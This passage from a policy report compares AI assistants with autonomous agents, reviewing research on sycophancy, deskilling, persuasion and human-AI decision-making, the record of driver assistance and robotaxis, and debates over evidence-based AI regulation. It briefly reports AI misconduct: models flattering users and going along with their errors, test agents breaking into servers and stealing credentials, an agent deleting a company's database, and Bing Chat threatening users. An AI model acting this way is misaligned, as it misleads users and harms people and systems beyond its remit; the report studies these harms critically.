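An assistant's errors can cause harm if users don't notice them, and so can users' errors if the assistant doesn't object. *When helpfulness backfires* (2025) tested whether models would object to a user's error. Researchers asked five models to write a message telling patients to switch from one drug to another, although the two were the same drug under different names. The models could match the names, yet the three GPT models complied every time. They did better when the researchers told them they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first.

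Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same tendency. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' behaviour about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with an agreeable model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more, which gives companies a commercial reason not to fix the problem.

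Companies can quickly correct an assistant's extreme flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and began withdrawing it within days, after many users complained. Milder flattery is less likely to prompt complaints because people like it.

Agents run on the same models as assistants, so they probably share the fault. Their users also have less chance to reconsider a mistaken instruction before the agent acts on it.

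### Loss of skill

Until recently, the evidence on lost skill came mostly from self-reports, as in Anthropic's survey of Claude users. Researchers have since measured skill loss in people working without AI.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using software to highlight possible growths on screen. The software was an assistant in the strictest sense, since highlighting was all it did. They compared colonoscopies done without the software before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one growth that could turn into cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in workload or in the patients could explain part of the fall.

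An assistant's effect on learning can depend on its design. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school pupils either one of two mathematics chatbots or no chatbot. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than pupils with none, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. The second chatbot, which gave hints based on teachers' advice and withheld the answers, improved practice scores even more and largely avoided the later loss.

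*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found something similar among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Within the AI group, people who had the assistant write the code generally scored under 40%, while those who asked it for explanations scored 65% or more. These subgroups were tiny and participants chose how to use the assistant, but the pattern suggests that handing over a task harms learning more than getting help with it. If so, agents should harm people's skills more than assistants do, at least when people are still learning the work.

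### Persuasion

The experiments on persuasion are large and well controlled. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

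| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed. Its advantage seems to come from volume, as it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and 12 with them. The claims' accuracy made little difference, and readers were largely unable to judge it.

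In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21p over the comparison group, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7p. But most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision after about four and a half months.

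Other studies also show that open persuasion by AI is strong. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

Hidden persuasion looks much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment with 3,160 people. Over eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. One possible reason is that the topic seldom comes up when people use a chatbot for other things. The result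 eases the worry that a company might slip its politics into an everyday assistant, though a 1-point shift across a whole electorate could still decide a close vote.

There is also a remedy for the open kind that is easy to apply. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested 60 policy positions on which AI had previously persuaded people. Some participants first saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's aim and its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 positions by an estimated 2 points or more, while a simpler label had little effect.

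In all these experiments, the researchers told the model to persuade. The results therefore show what an assistant can do for an operator who wants to change minds, rather than how it responds to ordinary requests, such as for a recipe. Keeping a person in charge of the decision is no defence against persuasion, because the persuader is trying to change that decision. Hackenburg and colleagues note that persuaders must still reach people and hold their attention. An agent that finds contacts and writes to them unprompted could remove part of that obstacle, so persuasion is a risk of both designs.

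### Whether people and AI do better together

The usual case for assistants assumes that a person with AI advice decides better than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. The losses were mainly in decision tasks. Combinations did better at creating something, such as a text or an image, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

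Most of those experiments used systems older than today's language models, so later trials are a useful test. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors difficult cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those who could not, and about the same as GPT-4 working alone.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, found a much larger loss among the public. Given ten medical scenarios directly, language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When 1,298 people worked through the scenarios, those who consulted the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used their usual methods. Some of those using the models left out important details, and others overlooked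 a correct suggestion.

Both trials fit the pooled result for decisions. They also suggest that as models improve, human decision-makers will lower average accuracy on more tasks. Even on those tasks, somebody has to answer for the decision, and a human check that slightly worsens the typical result may still be worth having if it stops a rare disaster. "AI alone" in these experiments also means an AI that only gives an answer, whereas an agent would order the tests and prescribe the drug.

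### The two designs side by side

None of these studies gave one group an assistant and another an agent for the same task and measured the harm. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands comes closest, but it compared two ways of checking one agent. Any overall ranking of the two designs is therefore a matter of judgement, because the studies differ in their tasks, people and kinds of evidence.

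| Harm | Design | Worst known result | How widespread | Time to notice | Whether it can be undone | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins during tests | Agent | Stolen credentials and some private data | Dozens of incidents of varying seriousness at the major AI companies | Days for Hugging Face, ten weeks from the first note for OpenAI | Servers and credentials yes, leaked data no | Logs and incident reports |
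| Data loss | Agent | 30-hour outage | Unknown | At once | Yes, in the one case here | Anecdote |
| Emotional reliance | Assistant | Deaths, with the cause disputed | Perhaps 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a week | Months or years | Attachment perhaps, a death never | Lawsuits, and a trial without a chatbot-free group |
| Agreement with mistakes | Both | More stubborn users | All 11 models in one study | Days if extreme, otherwise slow | A model update yes, a broken friendship perhaps | Experiments |
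| Loss of skill | Assistant, probably agent too | Fewer growths found by doctors | Unknown | Months, if anyone tests people without AI | Untested | One observational study, two experiments |
| Persuasion | Both | 12.9-point change in opinion, mostly temporary | Depends on who uses it | Hard to notice outside experiments | Mostly fades | Large experiments |

Assistants have the worse record of severe harm, but the potential harm from agents is more worrying. Families attribute deaths to chatbots, while companies lost data and working time because of the agents in these cases. But the agents at Hugging Face happened to be looking for information about a test. With the same access to a hospital's systems, they could have hurt people while pursuing the same goal.

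The harms also spread differently. Far more people use assistants than agents, so even a rare harm from assistants reaches many users. But many copies of one agent model can go wrong together, as 700 did in July, and a single copy can harm people who never chose to use it.

The clearest difference between the harms from agents and from assistants is how soon people notice them. Feng and colleagues distinguish immediate harms, such as leaked private information, from gradual ones, such as lost skill. They are writing about autonomous systems, but the Polish doctors lost skill while using a tool that only highlighted part of a screen, and their hospitals would not have known if nobody had compared the figures. Agents leave logs, which make their mistakes easier to find if somebody reads them, but OpenAI had evidence of the message board in late May and did not act on it in time. Moving people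 from agents to assistants would therefore reduce some harms that are fairly easy to see, but not several that take much longer to notice.

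## Learning from driver assistance and driverless cars

Since about 2012, car makers have faced a choice similar to the one between AI assistants and autonomous agents. They could sell cars that steer and brake while a person watches, or wait until they could sell cars that need no driver. There is far more evidence about their choice, since nobody has yet run a large trial comparing assistants with agents.

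Engineers distinguish driver assistance from driverless cars using six levels of automation, which Mueller sets out in *Advanced driver assistance*. At Level 0 the driver does everything, and at Level 1 the car handles one part of the driving, such as keeping its distance. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed for long stretches, but the driver must keep watching the road. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions and signals the driver to take over when necessary. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo robotaxi, needs no driver within a set area or under set conditions. A Level 5 car would drive itself everywhere, but nobody has built one.

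A Level 2 car is closer to a supervised agent than to an assistant, although companies sell Level 2 as "driver assistance". The car keeps driving unless a person stops it, whereas an e-mail that an assistant drafts has no effect until a person sends it. The nearest thing to an assistant in a car is a navigation app or a blind-spot warning.

### Google's test in 2012

Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, nearly chose Level 2. By autumn 2012 its software could keep a car in a single freeway lane, and the team lent Lexus cars to volunteers from elsewhere in Google for their commutes. According to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), the volunteers promised in writing to watch the road the whole time and knew that a camera was filming them. Crider (2020) reports that John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said the planned product was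 called "Autopilot" and that anyone who stopped paying attention would lose the car.

The volunteers liked the system. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But over the following weeks, many of them stopped watching the road. One man turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop. Others slept, stared at their phones or put on make-up, according to CleanTechnica's *Google/Waymo Stopped Testing Level 3 Self-Driving Tech After Testers Literally Fell Asleep* (2017). Google considered ways to keep drivers alert, then gave up the product and set out to build a car that needed no driver. It also wanted to serve people who cannot drive. Many staff left for projects with a better chance of reaching the market, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Business Insider's *Here's the biggest thing Google got wrong about self-driving cars*.

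Google knew by then that people stopped paying attention even when they had promised to pay attention and were on camera. Astro Teller of Google's research lab later said that the cars had driven flawlessly, in an interview quoted in Afflictor's *The Cars Performed Flawlessly. The People Did Not*. The test therefore could not show how many crashes inattention would cause, or whether these commuters were any less safe than tired people driving themselves.

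Google guessed the rest. It guessed that no design would keep drivers alert enough, although its account includes no test of such designs. It guessed that it could build a fully driverless car in a reasonable time, and then needed eight years to open a driverless service to the public. It also guessed that a computer would make fewer mistakes than it prevented. The Volpe Center's *Realizing Self-Driving Vehicles* (2016) reports that Chris Urmson, a co-founder of the project, argued that year that human error caused 94% of accidents, but that figure doesn't measure how many new errors a computer would introduce. Much like readers of the later forecasts about agents, Google knew the kind of harm but not its size.

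### How partial automation has done

Other companies sold the kind of partial automation that Google had shelved. By 2023, it was available on more than half of new models in the United States, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), which insurers fund.

The clearest evidence concerns BMW and Nissan cars from model years 2013 to 2019. The institute's sister organisation compared insurance claims for the same models with and without various features. Automatic emergency braking reduced claims, but adding partial automation brought no statistically significant further reduction. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then examined police reports from 17 states. Nissan Rogues with partial automation had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, compared with 54% fewer for those with only emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. However,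 the apparent benefit of partial automation was just as large on slow roads, where drivers would rarely use it. It was also greatest in the dark, and the cars with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights.

Neither study could determine whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and newer systems may be better. Mueller, of IIHS, says nobody knows whether partial automation improves safety.

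Two fatal crashes in early 2024 show how supervision can fail. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) describes how Ford cars using the BlueCruise system hit stationary cars at over 70 mph and killed three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. In San Antonio the driver was distracted, probably by the car's navigation screen. In Philadelphia the driver had been drinking, was probably using a phone, and was going about 27 mph over the limit.

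Ford had installed a camera that alerted drivers after they looked away from the road for five seconds. But a brief glance at the road reset the timer, and the camera could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. Ford had also designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because false alarms could make the car brake for no reason. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this, so drivers might reasonably have expected the car to handle the hazard for which they were most needed.

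The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes involving driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). Calculating a crash rate from this count would also require the number of miles driven, and the system is not always to blame. In *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, Campbell (2026) reports a case in which the driver had overridden it.

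### How Waymo has done

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rate. In *Rise of the machines*, written for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made the main independent comparison of that rate with human drivers' rate. Companies must report scrapes that most drivers would ignore, so they read the reports of 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They then compared Waymo's rate with the rate in police records for human drivers in the same areas and years, leaving out freeways.

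Waymo's own figures are newer and run to June 2026. They use methods that its staff have published in peer-reviewed papers. The last column of the table gives 95% confidence intervals, which show how far chance could have shifted each result. The intervals for Waymo's own figures were calculated for this report from its crash counts, treating the human benchmark as exact.

| Source | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
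|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 50 million | Would be reported to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 50 million | Injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

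The intervals do not cover errors in the human benchmark, which can be large. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars mostly drive, and adds an allowance for injuries that people never report. Its cars had 76% or 90% fewer injury crashes, depending on the benchmark. But when Teoh and colleagues counted all the crashes that people would report, they found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco and none in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

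Injuries were lower partly because almost half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed had nobody inside. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that Waymo is better than a careful driver.

Deaths are still too rare to compare. At the human rate in the study by Teoh and colleagues, 271.3 million miles would involve about six fatal crashes, and Waymo does not yet publish a separate result for fatal crashes. These figures also do not apply to other companies. Tesla now runs robotaxis too, and Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that NHTSA is reviewing a petition over claims that they speed in school zones.

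### Why the two records cannot be compared directly

Cicchino and Teoh and colleagues used different comparison groups, so their results don't show that full autonomy prevents most crashes and partial automation prevents none. Cicchino compared cars that had partial automation with similar cars that lacked it. Teoh and colleagues compared robotaxis with everyone else on the road, including people in old cars without emergency braking.

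Partial automation and Waymo's cars are also used in different conditions. People mostly use partial automation on fast highways, where crashes are relatively rare but severe. Waymo's figures exclude freeways, and nearly half of the crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less. The cities where Waymo now operates get little or no snow, and Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended service in Atlanta because of floods, when a private owner might have kept driving.

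*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) points out that a Level 2 car's crash rate also depends on who is supervising it, and argues that researchers should judge the person and the machine together. The same car may be safe with an attentive driver but dangerous with a bored one. Waymo's cars have no driver supervising them, though they can request advice from remote staff. A fair comparison would need both designs on the same roads in the same weather, with ordinary people supervising the Level 2 cars.

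### How each path was corrected

Driverless cars were introduced slowly, in places where somebody could stop them. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023, and a small service in Austin in 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public service. It has also required companies to report test crashes since 2014, and NHTSA added a national reporting rule in 2021. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used mileage that companies had filed with Californian agencies to compare crash rates at the different stages.

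California used its permit power against Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. On 24 October the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company soon stopped driverless service nationwide. General Motors ended funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

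The permits allowed the state to act within 22 days, but they did not prevent the injury. They also relied on companies to report honestly. California accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging, and the company later admitted giving federal regulators a false report.

Driver assistance spread through private sales, without a permit for each city, and regulators corrected it mainly through recalls. NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021. In December 2023, 28 months later, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update with more warnings. The repair was quick and cheap, but in April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, because updated cars were still crashing.

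Information also arrived more slowly. The NTSB found that Ford's cars did not directly transmit signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off, so the company could learn of a crash late. IIHS published its analysis of the BMW and Nissan cars when the cars were five to eleven years old. By then, carmakers were offering partial automation on most new models.

The more autonomous design thus turned out to be easier to correct, which suggests that keeping a person in charge is not always the cautious choice. It was easier to correct because robotaxi companies owned their fleets, operated in a few cities and needed permission in California, not because the cars were autonomous. A company could have run supervised cars in the same way, and driverless cars would be much harder to recall if companies had sold them to millions of households.

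### What carries over to software agents

The lesson about supervising nearly reliable systems applies well to AI agents. Google's volunteers relaxed because the car almost always worked, and the people testing Claude Code likewise refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Ford's camera measured where drivers were looking instead of whether they had noticed a hazard. Similarly, a record of clicks on an "approve" button shows that users approved a command, but not whether they noticed its dangers.

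Driver assistance also suggests that it is better for machines to monitor people than the reverse, because people get bored watching a machine, while a machine can keep watching all day. With automatic emergency braking, the person drives and the system intervenes only when they miss something. Mueller reports that systems with both a warning and automatic braking cut rear-end crashes by half, compared with 27% for a warning alone. Similarly, a person could make a payment themselves and have a program block it if the account number looked wrong.

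The handover problem is less severe in software. A car at 70 mph cannot wait while its driver works out what is happening, but most agents can pause for an hour before sending a payment. The record of Level 2 driver assistance is therefore weak evidence against AI assistants, which do nothing until a person acts. It is stronger evidence against agents that keep working while somebody is supposed to be watching.

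The ability to measure safety carries over least. Driving is a bounded task with a clear unit of exposure, the mile, and Teoh and colleagues could draw on 222 billion human miles for comparison. Even so, the measurements are fragile. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that reported incidents involving automated vehicles fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, but mileage grew about 3.3-fold, so total reported incidents nearly doubled. Some of the fall in the rate may be artificial, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents in June 2025.

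For a narrow job such as paying invoices, a firm could count wrong payments per thousand and compare its agent with its clerks. But an agent like OpenClaw might both sort photographs and negotiate with a landlord. Its errors have no common unit, and its owner may never notice some of them, such as a leaked address.

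## Working out whether to act now or wait

Robotaxi regulators could use crash reports and mileage data. Anyone choosing between assistants and agents has much less evidence, and the products change faster than it accumulates. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

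The report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, traces the dilemma to two gaps in knowledge: researchers cannot reliably predict from tests how an AI system will behave in use, and developers do not publish everything they know about their systems. Slow lawmaking adds to the problem.

The report itself shows how quickly evidence goes out of date. It drew on work published before December 2025 and found that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were finishing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour assignments that its researchers gave them. A success rate below half is not reliable, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but a rule drafted around half-hour tasks would already look dated.

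### How much evidence is enough

When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said policy had to rest on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote both men in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and warn that such demands can help delay regulation, whatever the intention behind them.

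The main precedents Casper and colleagues cite are tobacco and fossil fuels, whose defenders kept asking for more research before anyone acted. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues add that the available evidence on AI is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a system can run well for a long time before it fails badly, as the space shuttle did before the Challenger disaster.

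The comparison with tobacco is a fair warning about motives, but it does not show that today's requests for evidence are insincere. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so the industry was disputing existing evidence. By contrast, there is little evidence about the slower effects of agents, such as what happens to a profession that delegates most of its work. Leaded petrol is a closer parallel, because the evidence in 1925 was also incomplete and people with money at stake interpreted the gaps optimistically.

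To get round this problem, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They argue that a lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process rules, including registering advanced models with the government, reporting serious incidents, protecting whistleblowers and documenting how to shut a system down. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the fifteen fully in place, and the United Kingdom and the United States had one each.

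This is persuasive for most of the list, but process rules are not always cheaper than substantive ones. A small developer might spend more on an independent risk assessment, which is a process rule, than on adding an approval step to large payments, which is a substantive one. Some substantive rules are cheap enough to justify with little evidence.

The other side has also changed its position. In 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues found these proposals too vague to act on, and complained that five of the seventeen had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. A year later the same seventeen and three others published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues,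 2025) in the journal Science. They now argued that policy should generate evidence as well as follow it, and that where experts disagree about a risk, policymakers should look for ways to get evidence sooner. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that governments can help scientists work towards a consensus, including on what is not yet known.

Advocates of acting now and advocates of waiting still disagree about how much evidence should be needed to justify a burdensome restriction. Both groups could support a duty to report incidents involving agents, but they would probably disagree about banning agents that buy things unsupervised.

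### The case against early restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed argument against restricting AI on present evidence. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they examine three ways to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do with accidents among similar drivers, but AI-caused extinction has no similar cases. The second is to use theory, as astronomers do when they estimate asteroid risk partly from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop and how people will govern it, so only the third, personal judgement, is left.

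Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median among people with a strong forecasting record was 0.38%. Participants had a financial incentive to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. A good record on other questions also does little to show whose estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster whose probabilities are accurate except that they never go below 1%. Under one common scoring method, exposing this fault would take roughly a hundred million forecasts.

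They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development because of such numbers, and should prefer policies that do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

The argument is about extinction, and most of the harms that agents have caused so far are more ordinary. A bank could estimate how often agents send money to the wrong account, much as an insurer estimates car accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts can be useful when the stakes are lower. They also rely on the principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A foundation deciding what to fund, or a company deciding whether its product should ask before acting, does not have to meet that standard, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers.

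One reader objected in a comment on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they are likely to increase the risk, as the essay claims. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. That may well be right as a political principle, but it does not establish which policy is safer.

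*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) proposes resilience as an alternative, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Its overall approach to catastrophic risks combines resilience with reducing uncertainty, which it treats as a policy goal in its own right. The hosting company built this kind of resilience when it extended its delay on deletions after an agent wiped a start-up's database. It could do so without estimating whether agents, employees or hackers were the greatest danger.

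Kapoor and Narayanan do not rule out all restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they say a measure is more extraordinary, and so harder to justify, if it acts on anticipated instead of demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. A law requiring approval for large purchases would do fairly well on this test, because agents already make mistakes and a legislature would have debated the law. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June would do badly, at least because it bypassed the normal process of government.

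Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience requires many public bodies to work together, which the US government does poorly. Resilience also works best against harms that somebody notices. A hospital can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't restore doctors' lost skills that way.

Whether to act now or wait depends largely on how long there is to prepare. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that AI will probably begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will overturn most assumptions about what AI cannot do. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) concludes that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time for an international agreement. He was responding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

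METR's findings at Anthropic support the view that change is happening quickly in AI companies' research, while the public's slow adoption of agents suggests slower change elsewhere. Someone worried about buying the wrong product therefore has more time to prepare than someone worried about what agents do inside AI companies.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have a standard concept for analyzing decisions that are hard to undo, called option value. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a natural area, and Claude Henry independently studied the same kind of choice. They showed that comparing average costs and benefits leads people to make irreversible decisions too readily. When more information is coming, a choice that can still be changed has extra value because the decision-maker can use that information. This is true even for someone who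 does not mind taking risks.

Suppose that flooding a valley for a dam would bring a net gain of 6 if the valley is ordinary and a net loss of 4 if it holds something precious, and that each is equally likely. Building now gives an average gain of 1, which is better than never building. Now suppose that a survey would show within a year which kind of valley it is, and that a year's delay reduces the result by 1 either way. After the survey, the dam would be built only if the valley is ordinary, so waiting gives an equal chance of gaining 6 or nothing. That averages 3, or 2 after subtracting 1 for the delay, so waiting is better than building now.

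The newness of agents is a reason to hold them back only if their spread would be harder to undo than the restrictions. Their spread is hard to undo, because firms that have let their clerks go cannot easily return to assistants. But restrictions can be hard to undo too. Bengio and colleagues point out that some governments decide which models to regulate by how much computing power went into training them. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which may make those thresholds less effective. Meanwhile, officials and companies have organised their work around the thresholds.

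Laws also differ in how easily governments can change them. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) compare several in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. The European Union's AI Act is hard to amend as a whole but includes procedures for updating some important provisions. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI after fifteen months. The order left the government freer to change course, but it also gave companies little reason to build anything that depended on it.

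### Two models of adopting a risky technology

Two economic models based on this reasoning lead to conflicting advice about speed. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) describe an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If so, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to the technology's capability.

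People learn by watching the clock. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Suppose they start with a belief of 20%, and a disaster, if there is to be one, takes five years to arrive on average. After five quiet years the belief falls to about 8%. A sector should switch when

G > μ × λ × η × L

where G is what it gains per year by switching now, μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, η is the chance of being unable to switch back, and L is the total future loss from being stuck.

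Under this rule, the sectors that could do the least damage switch first and the others follow as μ falls. Adoption starts slowly and, under fairly weak conditions, speeds up later. When potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should usually spread more slowly. Faster improvement increases L, because the damage grows with capability. It also places more of the benefits in the distant future, so a delay of a few years sacrifices relatively little. Firms switch too early if they bear only part of the damage. A government can correct this with taxes set for each sector or, less precisely, by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

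For agents, this suggests letting them sort e-mail well before letting them prescribe drugs. But the result depends on the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate however few sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that many misuses can become apparent without wide adoption, and they advise caution about using their conclusions.

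Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces that assumption, which he calls "lab learning", with learning by doing, in which harm shows up only when people use the technology. His model has two periods. Adoption brings a benefit b per period and, with probability μ, does damage d, which is larger than b. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

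If adoption is easy to reverse, it pays to adopt fully at once when

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

where δ, slightly below 1, discounts the second period. The last term is the benefit of carrying on after the first period has shown that the technology is safe. (The January 2024 draft then simplifies this condition with a minus sign where there should be a plus.) With invented values of b = 10, d = 30 and δ = 0.9, full adoption is worthwhile up to a μ of about 49%. Without the chance to learn, the limit would be 33%. A government could therefore expect a loss in the first period and still be right to go ahead, because of what it would find out.

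If adoption is irreversible, the same values justify full adoption only up to about 21%. At 33%, adopting halfway is best, because it risks less and still has a fair chance of revealing the harm.

Whether laboratory research can reveal the harms of agents before release depends on the harm. Researchers learned from a test that agents would break into another company's servers, and from an experiment that people overlook dangerous commands. But standard tests can miss a harm. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as before on standard tests. It is even harder to find out without real use how sellers will behave once most of their customers are programs. Waymo's record suggests a middle course of limited release, since researchers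 learned a good deal about injuries from its service in a handful of cities before most Americans could ride in one of its cars.

### A worked example

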